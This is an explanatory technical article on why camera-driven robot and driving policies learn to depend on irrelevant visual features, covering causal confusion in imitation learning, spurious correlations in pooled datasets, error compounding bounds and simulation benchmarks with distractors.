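# Robustness of learned control policies to visual distractors and spurious features

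## How a camera-driven controller can come to depend on irrelevant things

Many robots and some cars run on learned controllers, which are neural networks that turn camera images into movements. Such a controller can do well throughout training and testing while relying on something in the images that is irrelevant to its task, such as the colour of a wall, and then act wrongly when that thing changes. Researchers in robotics and machine learning study how this dependence arises, how to detect it before a machine is used, and how to remove it.

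*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration, a thought experiment in which a neural network learns to drive by copying a human driver. Its input images show the windshield and the dashboard, which has an indicator that lights up as soon as the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. A second network gets the same images with the dashboard masked out and learns to brake for pedestrians. Both reproduce the recorded driving with little error, but only the second drives well on the road.

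The light predicts braking in the recordings because the driver brakes for many frames at a time. Suppose the camera takes ten frames a second, the driver brakes for three seconds, and the light follows the pedal with a delay of one frame. The rule "brake when the light is on" then matches the driver's behavior on every frame except the one in which braking starts and the one just after it ends. A rule that looks for pedestrians has to solve a much harder visual problem to do as well. But when the network drives by the light rule, nobody else presses the brake to turn the light on, so the car never brakes.

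*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) retells the example and adds that a hazard on the road is the common cause, since it makes the driver brake, which turns on the light. De Haan and colleagues call the error causal misidentification, which means mistaking an effect or correlate of the demonstrator's action for its cause. Its telltale sign is that a policy drives worse when given more information.

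### Policies and how they learn

A policy is the learned function that turns what a system observes into its next action. An observation is the input the policy receives at a given moment, which includes camera images, often readings from the robot's own joints, and sometimes a written instruction. It rarely captures the full state of the world; for example, a camera image can show a cup but not how heavy it is.

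A policy works in a closed loop when each action changes what it observes next, so errors can compound. This also causes distribution shift, a difference between the situations a policy trained on and those it meets in use, even if the scenery is unchanged. A policy trained on recordings of human driving learns from situations the human's actions led to, but on the road it meets situations its own actions lead to.

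In imitation learning, engineers train a policy to reproduce a demonstrator's actions. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, treats the recordings as a list of observation-action pairs and adjusts the network until it predicts the action from the observation. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, where reward is a number the designer assigns to outcomes. A car trained this way would hit things and lose reward whenever it waited for the light, so training would probably correct the dashboard mistake. But if a background never varies during training, a policy can rely on it without losing any reward until the background changes.

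A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) reserves the term for models that generate the control commands themselves, which excludes systems where a language model only chooses among ready-made skills. VLAs typically output actions in chunks of several steps. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) gives chunks of 4 and 50 steps as examples. In the policies that *Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies* (2026) examines, the robot carries out the whole chunk before it takes another observation, so one misread image can affect the arm's movement until the chunk ends.

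### Three kinds of change in the image

Suppose a robot arm has learned to put a carrot on a plate, and then something in its camera image changes. Whether the arm should move differently depends on what changed.

A distractor is anything visible that should make no difference to the right action, such as new paint on the wall, a slightly dimmer lamp or an unneeded cup at the far end of the table. A policy should be invariant to distractors, meaning that its action should stay the same when they change. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) make this criterion precise by referring to an expert. They call a change visual if it alters the images at the start of the task, and behavioural if it alters what an expert would do. New paint is visual only. Valle and colleagues test for invariance without having to define success.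 They run the robot with and without the change, measure the distance between the two paths, and count a failure if it exceeds a tolerance. They allow a tolerance because the same robot given the same task twice does not move identically.

Placing a box between the gripper and the carrot changes both the image and the correct behaviour. An expert would go around the box, and a policy that was invariant to it would hit it. The cup from the far end of the table also becomes an obstacle if it is moved into the arm's path, so knowing that an object is extra is not enough to determine how a policy should respond. Moving the carrot changes the correct behaviour too. In that case, Valle and colleagues require the path to shift roughly in proportion to the distance the target moved. They use a lower bound to detect policies that fail to react and an upper bound to detect those that overreact.

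Moving the camera changes nothing on the table, so the arm should make the same movement as before, and Gao and colleagues accordingly class viewpoint as a visual change. But it does change how places in the image correspond to places in space. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) explains that the policy has to convert a picture taken from the camera's perspective into a movement in the robot's coordinates, and that this conversion depends on where the camera sits relative to the robot. An ordinary image-based policy isn't given the camera's position. It has to work out where the robot is from the demonstrations alone, according to *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies* (2026), and so it overfits to the camera positions in them. A policy may therefore attend only to the carrot and still reach for the wrong spot after someone bumps the camera.

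Whether the correct action stays the same when the camera moves depends on how engineers define the commands. *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) points out that it does if the commands are relative to the robot's base. Some recent systems define commands relative to the camera by design, so the correct numbers change when the camera moves. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) states the requirement in terms of the intended action, so that two views of the same physical state, with the same instruction, should lead to the same movement.

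Benchmarks often mix these kinds of change, so their scores need careful reading. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) defines visual distractions as variations in the input that are irrelevant to the task, and includes random object colours, video backgrounds and camera positions. The definition fits colours and backgrounds well, but coping with a new camera position takes more than ignoring irrelevant input.

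A score that combines several kinds of change can hide which ones affect a policy. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a simulated test of VLAs, has an "objects layout" category that covers both adding unneeded objects and moving the target. A policy that has memorised where to reach could succeed when objects are added but fail when the target moves, and several models showed roughly that pattern when Fei and colleagues separated the two. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an average loss of 37.6 percentage points for one VLA over four kinds of visual change, but the loss was 1.7 points for new backgrounds and 84.9 for new camera positions, so the average greatly overstates that model's sensitivity to backgrounds.

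### New features, spurious features and crafted images

A policy can also fail for different reasons when the image changes but the right action does not. The image may contain something new, such as a purple tablecloth when every tablecloth in training was white. Or the change may involve a spurious feature, which was correlated with the right action in the training data but does not cause or determine it. Acting on spurious features instead of the features that determine the right action is called shortcut learning.

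*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) formally defines two kinds of shift between training and testing for image classifiers. A feature z that does not determine the answer y (for a controller, the action) contributes to diversity shift if it occurs in only one of the two settings, so that p(z) · q(z) = 0, where p and q are probabilities in training and testing. It contributes to correlation shift if it occurs in both settings but predicts different answers, so that p(y | z) ≠ q(y | z). Most of the training methods the paper compares beat ordinary training on at most one of the two shifts.

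*CUPID* (2025) describes a physical robot that relied on a spurious feature of this kind. The robot had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it out horizontally if nothing lay on top and vertically if another book did. In the demonstrations, a white background tended to accompany the horizontal pull, and the policy learned this association. When tested against a white background, it often pulled horizontally even with a book stacked on top, and the stacked book fell. It succeeded in 44% of trials.

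The way a robot fails can help show whether the cause is an unfamiliar view or a learned shortcut. A robot should fumble if the view is unfamiliar, but carry out the wrong task competently if it is following a shortcut. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tuned a VLA on a real arm with one instruction always filmed from viewpoint A and another always from viewpoint B. Given the second instruction from viewpoint A, the arm carried out the first. Kim and colleagues ran a similar test in simulation, swapping the views of two groups of tasks. Their baseline policy never completed the task it was given but frequently performed one that had been paired with that view in training. Changing the camera position in these tests changes both the geometry and a spurious feature, so a drop in success alone would not have shown which one caused the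 failures.

An adversarial example is an image deliberately crafted to make a particular network err. An attacker computes a pattern and puts it in the pixels or on a sticker. The pattern need not have accompanied any action in the training data, and it would be unlikely to appear by accident. Distractors and spurious features, by contrast, can cause errors without an attacker, for example when someone redecorates a room.

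### Measures of failure

The basic measure for robots is the success rate, the share of trials in which the policy completes its task. This measure is coarse, and Valle and colleagues note that a check on the final state can miss dropped objects and collisions along the way. Physical trials are also slow, so researchers often run only a few. In one of their studies, Gao and colleagues ran five trials per condition for each model, so a single trial changes the success rate for that condition by 20 percentage points.

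The absolute drop is the success rate under the original conditions minus the rate under changed conditions, in percentage points. The relative drop is that difference divided by the original rate. A policy that falls from 90% to 60% and one that falls from 40% to 10% both have an absolute drop of 30 points, but the first has lost a third of its successes and the second has lost three quarters. Because the absolute drop can't exceed the original success rate, a weak policy can look robust when judged by that measure alone.

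The generalization gap is average performance under training conditions minus average performance under the conditions of use. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

GenGap(π) = R(π, M_train) − R(π, M_test)

where π is the policy, M_train and M_test are the collections of situations for training and testing, and R is the expected return, meaning the average total reward over such a collection. If a success earns 1 and a failure 0, R is the success rate and the gap is an absolute drop. Kirk and colleagues recommend it only as a supplement to test performance, because a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero. There is a further catch for anyone who wants to apply the number to a real machine. The gap depends on how often each situation occurs in use, and a benchmark that gives every kind of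 change equal weight does not measure that.

### Why the dependence is a safety problem

A controller that relies on the background makes a wrong movement, whereas an image classifier with the same fault mislabels a picture. The falling book is a mild case, and the same error with a car or a heavier arm could injure someone. The consequences also persist, because the next action starts from the state the last one left. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot in a state from which its original plan cannot continue.

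Tests under training conditions can miss this fault. The weakest such test compares the policy's predictions with demonstrations held back from training. A policy that relies on the dashboard light passes because a human is also doing the braking in those recordings. When de Haan and colleagues displayed the previous action on the screen of the video game Pong, the resulting policy predicted held-out demonstrations better than one trained without it, but played worse. Letting the policy drive would quickly expose reliance on the dashboard light, but not reliance on a wall colour if the test track has the same walls as the training track.

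Questioning the model does not solve this problem either. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), which describes shortcut learning as still an open problem in end-to-end driving, cites a finding that driving VLAs' accuracy on questions about causes was unrelated to how accurately they predicted the vehicle's path. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, distinguishes demonstrated capability from reliability in use. A system with a hidden dependence on irrelevant features can be capable without being reliable.

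Every copy of a policy also has the same fault. Human drivers have different bad habits, so a confusing lamp at a junction misleads only some of them. A thousand cars running the same network are likely to misread that lamp in much the same way, and a backup copy fed the same images would make the same mistake. A fleet's accident record can therefore look good for years and then worsen everywhere at once when a feature that all the cars rely on changes.

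## Theory: why training does not remove the dependence

Training judges policies only by their performance on the training data, where a policy that relies on a spurious feature can score as well as one that does not. Which of them training produces then depends on incidental details such as the network's starting weights and the scale of its inputs. A few small mathematical models show how this happens. They leave out most of the complications of real robots, but most can be checked by hand.

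### Two copies of the same information

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, split an observation into two parts. Let s be the underlying state of the world, for example the positions of the objects in a video game. The policy receives

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

where θ labels the environment. The function f produces features that look the same in every environment, such as the player's character and its enemies. The function g_θ produces features that vary by environment, such as the backdrop of a particular level, and h joins the two into one observation. The rules of the game and the rewards never change. A policy that ignores g_θ therefore earns the same reward everywhere and has a generalization gap of zero.

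The backdrop is useful to a policy because g_θ also depends on the state. In a side-scrolling game, the clouds move backwards as the character runs forwards, so they show how far the character has run. A backdrop of pure noise would not provide this information.

Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that environments with the same dynamics but different appearances need not be treated as separate. They are one decision problem, and the policy was trained on only some of the ways it can look. On this view, the dependence on spurious features is ordinary overfitting, in which many policies fit the data but few capture the mechanism behind it.

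To get exact results, Song and colleagues use the linear-quadratic regulator, a textbook control problem in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the cost is quadratic. Both parts of the observation are now linear functions of the state, f(s) = W_c s and g_θ(s) = W_θ s. The matrix W_c is fixed, each environment has its own random W_θ, and neither matrix loses any information about the state. The policy is a matrix K that multiplies the observation to give the action.

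Let P be the matrix that gives the best action when applied to the state itself. In a single environment, every policy of the form

K = [α P W_cᵀ, (1 − α) P W_θᵀ]

produces exactly that action, whatever the number α. It takes a share α of the action from the constant features and the remaining share from the irrelevant ones, and the two shares add up to Ps. Only α = 1 works in other environments, but the training cost is the same for all of them.

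Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights in small steps that each reduce the training cost. Song and colleagues prove that it does not reach α = 1 in a one-step version of the problem. If it starts from zero weights in one environment, it ends at α = 1/2, because nothing in training distinguishes the copies and it weights them equally. With m training environments, the constant features supply m/(m + 1) of the action. Irrelevant features supply the rest, which is wrong in a new environment.

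Random initial weights add a second source of error. Gradient descent changes the weights only along directions that occur in the observations. With n state dimensions and p irrelevant ones, the observations from one environment span only n of the n + p dimensions. The weights keep their random initial components in the remaining p directions. These components have no effect during training but add random errors to the action in a new environment.

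The theorem gives the expected cost in new environments, which would be zero for the best policy. For training from zero weights, the expression simplifies to

n / (2(m + 1)²) × (1 + nm/p)

With n = 10 and p = 1000, this error is 1.26 after one training environment, compared with 5 for a policy that never acts. A few varied environments remove most of it, and after ten it is 0.045. Random starting weights with variance 1 add about 75 to the error after one environment and 50 after ten. The added error falls to about 1 only at 100 environments, which together cover all 1000 irrelevant dimensions. It is proportional to the variance of the starting weights. The calculation assumes that the irrelevant features of different environments point in entirely different directions. Environments that resemble each other would cover fewer dimensions.

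There is no such theorem for the full problem with many steps, only experimental evidence. Song and colleagues found that the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant dimensions, so a hundred times as many dimensions would make it about ten times as large. The gap given by the one-step formula does not grow this way. They suspect that gradient descent finds worse solutions in the many-step problem because its cost has a more complicated shape.

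In the same experiments, however, larger networks had a smaller gap. Song and colleagues replaced the single matrix K with a product of several matrices, which amounts to adding layers to the network, and in other runs they widened a two-layer version. The larger policies could not represent anything the original could not, since a product of matrices is still a matrix, but the overall size of the weights also shrank. Extra layers and width seem to steer gradient descent towards simpler solutions, an effect known as implicit regularization, so a bigger network need not depend more on irrelevant features. Learning theory offers formulas for estimating a gap from a network's trained weights, but they had very little predictive power here and could not have predicted this result.

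### A worked example

The following illustration uses invented numbers. A cart should stay on a mark on the floor, and x is its distance from the mark. Left alone, it drifts 20% further away at each step. With a control input u, its motion is

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t)

The demonstrator applies u = −0.9x, so the distance shrinks to 0.3 of its previous value at each step. The camera also picks up a marker in the background, whose reading is z = mx throughout training, where m is the change in the reading per unit of cart movement.

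An engineer fits a policy u = w_x·x + w_z·z to the demonstrations by least squares. Any weights with w_x + m·w_z = −0.9 reproduce them perfectly. Gradient descent from zero weights moves along the direction (1, m) and stops at

w_x = −0.9/(1 + m²) and w_z = −0.9m/(1 + m²)

The table gives the factor by which this policy multiplies the cart's distance from its mark at each step. The cart returns to its mark if the factor is between −1 and 1, and moves farther away if the factor is greater than 1.

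| Behaviour of the marker | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| As in training (z = mx) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Frozen at 0 | 0.75 | 1.11 |
| Reversed (z = −mx) | 1.2 | 1.92 |

The first row is 0.3 for every m, so the policy looks perfect both on held-out demonstrations and when it drives the cart in the training room. With m = 1, the weights on the true distance and the marker are both −0.45. Freezing the marker makes the cart return more slowly, but the system stays stable. Reversing the marker cancels the policy's correction, and the cart drifts away as it would with no control. With m = 3, the weight on the true distance is only −0.09, and freezing the marker makes the system unstable. This instability appears once m exceeds about 1.87.

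A marker that freezes at a nonzero reading causes a different fault. With m = 1 and the marker stuck at 1, the system remains stable, but the policy keeps pushing in one direction and the cart settles 1.8 units from its target.

The policy relies more on the marker as m grows because a feature that varies more gets a larger share of each training step. Starting from zero weights, the first step changes w_z m times as much as w_x. Xing and colleagues use the same calculation to explain why robot policies tend to follow visual cues and ignore instructions. In the large robot dataset they studied, images from different sources are far apart by their measure, while the instructions are close together. Their argument covers a linear model at the start of training, so it is a plausible guess for a real network.

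A marker that copies the distance exactly is an extreme case. Suppose its reading also jitters a little, independently of the cart. Then only w_x = −0.9 and w_z = 0 fit the demonstrations without error, and ordinary least squares finds those weights given enough data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a more general result, that plain linear regression learns no spurious correlation. It also finds that the correlation returns with regularization, here a penalty on large weights. In the cart example, let x have variance 1, m = 3 and the jitter variance 0.1, and add a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights. The fit becomes w_x = −0.16 and w_z = −0.24, and freezing the marker gives a factor of 1.04, which is unstable. Engineers commonly use such penalties because they reduce other kinds of overfitting.

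Demonstrations from a second room, where m has a different value, would remove the dependence on z, because w_x + m₁w_z = −0.9 and w_x + m₂w_z = −0.9 can both hold only if w_z = 0. One extra room is enough here because there is only one irrelevant dimension, but a camera image has many more.

### Data pooled from several sources

Developers of general-purpose robot policies pool datasets from different laboratories, so they have demonstrations from many rooms. But pooling can create a spurious correlation that none of the individual datasets contains. If one laboratory's demonstrations all show drawers in front of a grey wall and another's all show cups in front of a white wall, the colour of the wall predicts the task in the pooled data.

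Xing and colleagues analyse two equally large sources. Let u be the features that matter for the action, such as the task, and v the ones that don't, such as the background. Within each source, u and v are independent. The measure of the spurious correlation is the mutual information I(u, v), the number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other. They divide it by the average entropy of u and v, where entropy is the number of bits needed to specify a value (1 bit for two equally common values, 3 bits for eight). If the sources share no tasks and no backgrounds, this normalized mutual information is

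4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the entropies of u and v within each of the two sources. With one task and one background per source, C = 0 and the result is 1. Two of each give C = 4 and 0.5, and eight of each give C = 12 and 0.25. Xing and colleagues conclude that a lack of diversity within the sources strengthens the spurious correlation.

In their proof, the mutual information before normalization is exactly 1 bit for any C, because the background identifies which of the two sources a demonstration came from, whether each source has one background or eight. The normalized figure falls only because the entropies in the denominator grow.

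Diversity within each source may still help. The background alone determines what to do when each source has only one task. With eight tasks per source, it only narrows sixteen tasks to eight, and the policy has to use the instruction or the objects to choose among them. But the policy can still learn that a grey wall rules out the other eight, and it may then fail when someone asks for one of those in front of a grey wall.

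To remove the cue itself, the sources have to overlap. Suppose each has two equally common tasks and two equally common backgrounds. If they share one task, the mutual information falls from 1 bit to 0.5, and if they also share one background it falls to 0.25. For overlapping sources, Xing and colleagues give an upper bound on the normalized value,

(4 − L) / (C + 4 − L)

where L runs from 0 for no overlap to 4 for complete overlap. It adds up how often the shared tasks and backgrounds occur in each source. In the example with one shared task and one shared background, L = 2 and the bound is 0.33, while the true value is 0.17.

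The bound does not hold in general, though. Its proof drops terms that vanish when the shared values are equally common in both sources, which is not always the case. Suppose both sources contain the same two tasks and the same two backgrounds, but the first task and the first background each make up 99% of one source and 1% of the other. Then L = 4 and the bound is zero, yet the background still carries 0.86 bits about the task. If two laboratories each added only a few demonstrations of the other's tasks, nearly all of the dependence between background and task would remain.

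How often each task or background appears in each source matters more than whether the sources have any in common, and matching the frequencies of either tasks or backgrounds is enough to keep the background from predicting the task. If each task makes up the same share of both sources, knowing the source doesn't help predict the task, so neither does knowing the background, even if the sources share no backgrounds. This helps people who collect data, because repeating a list of tasks is usually easier than rebuilding another laboratory's room.

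Real collections are closer to the case without overlap. In Open X-Embodiment, a widely used pool of robot demonstrations from many laboratories, Xing and colleagues found that only 165 of 182,158 tasks occurred in more than one source, and only 3.7% of pairs of sources had any task in common. The assumption of independence within each source does not always hold either. In one source, people moving about changed the background, and these changes happened to coincide with changes of task.

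### Correlation and cause

De Haan and colleagues describe the problem causally. X is the observation at one moment, which consists of factors such as a pedestrian's position and the dashboard light, and A is the demonstrator's action. Some of these factors cause the action, and the rest are nuisance variables. Z is the observation and action one moment earlier. Because Z influences every factor in X, it can make a nuisance variable correlate with the causes of the action, and therefore with the action itself. De Haan and colleagues call Z a confounder, a common cause that makes two things vary together although neither causes the other. In the dashboard example, Z includes both the pedestrian and the braking that turned on the light.

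Behavioural cloning estimates p(A | X), the probability of an action A among recorded moments that looked like X. Once the policy drives, the quantity that matters is p(A | do(X)), where do(X) denotes an intervention that sets X from outside and so removes the arrows into it from Z. The dashboard light predicts braking in the recordings, but if a mechanic switched it on with a spare wire, the driver would brake no more often than usual.

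De Haan and colleagues treat any distribution shift as an intervention on X, so a policy that correctly predicts p(A | do(X)) for every X is robust to distribution shift. They prove that such a policy must have the correct set of causes for the action. Intervening on X removes the arrows into X, so the action then depends only on the factors with arrows leading to it. Two models that make the same predictions under every intervention must therefore have the same arrows into the action. The proof assumes faithfulness, meaning that two quantities are statistically independent only where the causal graph implies it.

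Standard causal discovery algorithms cannot separate causes from nuisance variables in the recordings when the past fully determines the present. This is the case for anything that moves by fixed laws of physics, and for parts of the image that never change, such as the frame of the windshield. The algorithms test whether a factor provides further information about the action once Z is known, which should be true only of a cause. But if the past determines the present, a true cause adds nothing to Z, so it fails the test along with the nuisance variables.

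De Haan and colleagues tried the test on MountainCar, a small simulated task. The state consists of two variables that are true causes of the action, and they added the previous action as a nuisance variable. On their own, the two causes carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information about the current action, and the nuisance variable carried 0.65. Given Z, the causes carried 0.013 and 0.019 bits and the nuisance variable 0.027. Someone relying on the values given Z would conclude either that none of the variables caused the action, because all three values are close to zero, or that the nuisance variable did, because its value is the largest.

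Brute-force search does not solve the problem either. Each factor may or may not be a cause, so n factors give 2ⁿ possible lists of causes, over a billion for n = 30, and many of them may fit the recordings equally well. Choosing among them requires information from outside the recordings, for instance from asking the demonstrator about new situations or letting candidate policies drive.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute the diagnosis of confounding. They point out that the policy in de Haan and colleagues' experiments observes all the relevant variables, so p(A | do(X)) equals p(A | X) and there is no true confounding. With unlimited data covering every situation, and a network flexible enough to represent the demonstrator, behavioural cloning would recover the right policy. They blame limited data or too restricted a network. The small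 errors that remain compound because the policy relies on features that predict the action well but also feed its own mistakes back to it. They agree that a cause hidden from the policy would be a real confounder and would do harm even with unlimited data.

The objection is mathematically correct, but it depends heavily on the data covering every situation. In the cart example, the marker matches the distance at every recorded moment, so a million more demonstrations from the same room would not separate the two. Good demonstrators seldom produce the unusual combinations that would. For example, a driver rarely brakes for no reason or ignores a pedestrian. Under both accounts, more recordings of the same kind may not help someone who has only the recordings.

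### How mistakes grow in the closed loop

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss from compounding errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the rate at which the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's, measured in situations that the demonstrator encountered. If J is the total expected cost, then

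J(policy) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε

Over T steps, the probability that the policy ever departs from the demonstrator's path is at most Tε. Once it departs, it may reach situations that no demonstration covered and could go wrong at every remaining step, making at most T errors. Multiplying the two bounds gives T²ε.

If mistakes had no consequences for later steps, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce an average of 0.1 mistakes in a 100-step task and 1 in a 1,000-step task. The bound allows up to 10 mistakes in the shorter task and 1,000 in the longer one. It therefore guarantees nothing for the longer task, since it allows a mistake at every step.

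The bound is a worst case, but some simple problems come close to it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites one in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. The learner sees the correct previous item during training but its own last prediction in use. Once it is wrong, it tends to stay wrong until another error reverses the first. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the paper's formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes over 100 steps and about 284 over 1,000. A policy that has learned to repeat its previous action has much the same problem.

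How fast mistakes accumulate depends on whether the demonstrator could recover from them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell show that the policy's extra cost over T steps is at most uTε, where ε is its error rate in the situations it reaches itself. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. It is small for a car that has drifted slightly within its lane, but for a robot that has dropped a glass it may be as large as the cost of failing every remaining step. Measuring ε requires the demonstrator to say what they would have done in the situations the policy reached, and recordings don't contain that information.

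Demonstrations that include some slips and recoveries also help. Spencer and colleagues consider the case in which the policy visits no situation more than C times as often as the demonstrator did. (This C is unrelated to the entropies above.) The extra cost is then at most TCuε, or T²ε if that is smaller. With C = 10, u = 1 and the same error rate, the extra cost of a 1,000-step task is at most 10, compared with 1,000 under the general bound. They speculate that many practical problems are of this kind. They accept that quadratic growth is unavoidable without further help from the demonstrator when the demonstrator never visited some of the policy's situations and the network can't represent the demonstrator exactly.

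These bounds count each action as either right or wrong, which suits a video game with a few buttons better than a robot arm. An arm's commands are continuous, and a policy almost never matches the demonstrator's exactly, so its error rate would be close to 1 and the bound would be useless. Researchers therefore measure the distance between the policy's action and the demonstrator's, and study how that distance grows.

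The worst case is considerably worse for continuous actions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look harmless. If the system may be unstable without control, no method that learns from recordings alone can rule this out. The same paper proves that plain behavioural cloning avoids the problem if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the demonstrator's usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains this growth in terms of stability, which is whether a small disturbance dies out. In the cart example, a disturbance can die out or grow. At a factor of 0.3, a disturbance of one centimetre is negligible after ten steps, while at 1.2 it grows to about six centimetres and at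 1.92 to almost seven metres.

None of these bounds predicts how a policy will perform in new scenery. They start from an error rate measured in the demonstrator's surroundings, where a policy that depends on the background can have an error rate of zero, as the cart policy does. Once the background changes, that rate no longer applies, and the bounds describe only how the new errors compound.

### What the models assume away

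In the linear-quadratic model and the cart example, the irrelevant features contain all the information the policy needs. A kitchen wall may suggest which task to carry out, but it does not show where the carrot is, so the policy still has to look at the carrot to reach it. Total reliance on the background, which makes the cart run away, should therefore be less common in practice than partial reliance, in which the robot moves competently towards the wrong goal. The model of pooled data fits partial reliance better, although it covers only two sources of equal size and measures how informative the background is rather than how much a trained network will use it.

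Song and colleagues also put the relevant and irrelevant features in separate parts of the observation. This makes the problem easier than it is in reality, and they note that penalizing the weights on the irrelevant part would solve it. Camera images mix the two kinds of features, since shadows fall across the objects that matter and the background shows between the robot's fingers. De Haan and colleagues likewise assume that the observation is already divided into meaningful factors. When they mixed the factors of MountainCar together, their method for finding the causes worked less well.

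All of the models take it for granted that the irrelevant features really are irrelevant, so they don't cover obstacles or new camera positions.

The results on gradient descent also concern policies that start from zero or random weights. A vision-language-action model usually starts from a network pretrained on a huge number of images and texts, so some features are easy for it to use before it sees any robot demonstrations. This pretraining could favour the carrot over the wall, since captions tend to mention objects, or it could favour whatever is largest in the picture, and none of these theorems establishes which.

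## Simulation experiments that change only the image

A simulator computes the physics and draws the picture in separate steps, so an experimenter can change how a scene looks without changing the laws of motion, the task or the reward. If a trained policy then scores lower, the drop must come from how it responds to the new picture. Tests on physical robots rarely isolate the image this well, because a new room usually has a different table and floor as well as different walls.

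Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, prove this for policies that react only to the current image. Let s be the underlying state of the simulated world and o the image. The policy takes action a with probability π(a | o), and the renderer with visual settings ξ draws image o with probability O_ξ(o | s). The chance of action a in state s is then

π_ξ(a | s) = Σ_o π(a | o) · O_ξ(o | s)

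and the visual settings affect the outcome only through this quantity. Repainting the scene therefore has exactly the same effect as keeping the old picture and swapping in a different policy. Suppose a policy jumps at a cliff edge with probability 0.95 when the background is black and 0.2 when it is purple. Painting the background purple does as much harm as replacing a good jumper with one that jumps one time in five.

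The proof does not explain why the behaviour changed. A dark filter may hide the cliff, in which case no policy could do well. The image may simply be unfamiliar, or it may lack a spurious feature that the policy relied on. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to remove or add a particular feature and see how the policy behaves.

### Removing and adding a cue

Song and colleagues trained reinforcement learning agents on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, rewarding them for moving forwards through each level. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a network's output, highlighted the timer on the scoreboard as well as clouds and textures in the background. Song and colleagues then trained an agent that could see only the scoreboard, and it still reached the training target of 5,000 points. Because the game responds in the same way to the same actions,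 an agent can use the timer instead of the terrain to choose its actions.

With the scoreboard covered by a black rectangle during training, the average reward on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between training runs was 40, so chance is unlikely to explain both gains. This is better evidence than the saliency maps, which show where a network is sensitive but not whether that sensitivity does harm. However, the gains were only about a tenth. The clouds were still visible and the unseen levels also had different terrain, so the experiment does not show how much of the remaining difficulty came from the image.

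De Haan and colleagues gave policies the previous action as an added cue. In Pong and two other Atari games, they printed it as a small number in the corner of the screen. In MountainCar and in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they supplied it as an extra input. The comparison policies had the same network and demonstrations, but saw the original screen in the Atari games and received random noise in place of the extra input in the other two tasks.

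All of the policies predicted held-out demonstrations with almost no error. As the number of demonstrations grew, the comparison policies approached the demonstrator's reward. Policies that could see the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. The Pong policy that predicted better but played worse is one of these. De Haan and colleagues did not alter the screen between training and use. The number on the screen was still correct, but during use it showed the policy's own last action, so a mistake could lead the policy to repeat it.

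They also reproduce an earlier driving result from Wang and colleagues, who trained two policies by imitation in the near-photorealistic game Grand Theft Auto V. Both saw the road from above, and one also received the car's recent path.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
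| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy with the lower prediction error drove about half as far as the other. The collision counts vary too much to add much evidence. De Haan and colleagues regard the table as strong evidence of causal misidentification, and it does show the telltale sign, which is that more information made driving worse. But a path record contains many things besides the driver's last action, and the comparison doesn't establish which of them misled the policy.

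### How much distraction a policy can take

The Sonic and Pong experiments each concern a single cue. Stone and colleagues used the Distracting Control Suite to measure how performance declines as distractions get stronger. They used six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies that includes a two-legged walker and a cart that must swing up a pole. Scores range from 0 to 1,000.

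Each kind of distraction has a strength between 0 and 1:

- **Camera.** At strength β, the camera can shift sideways, upwards and in roll by up to 90β degrees, and its distance from the scene can vary between 1 − 0.5β and 1 + 1.5β times the original. At 0.2, that means up to 18 degrees and between 0.9 and 1.3 times the distance.
- **Colour.** The red, green and blue values of every object can each move by up to β, on a scale from 0 to 1.
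- **Background.** A frame from one of up to 60 videos appears behind the scene. In one experiment, β is the weight of this frame when the simulator blends it with the original background.

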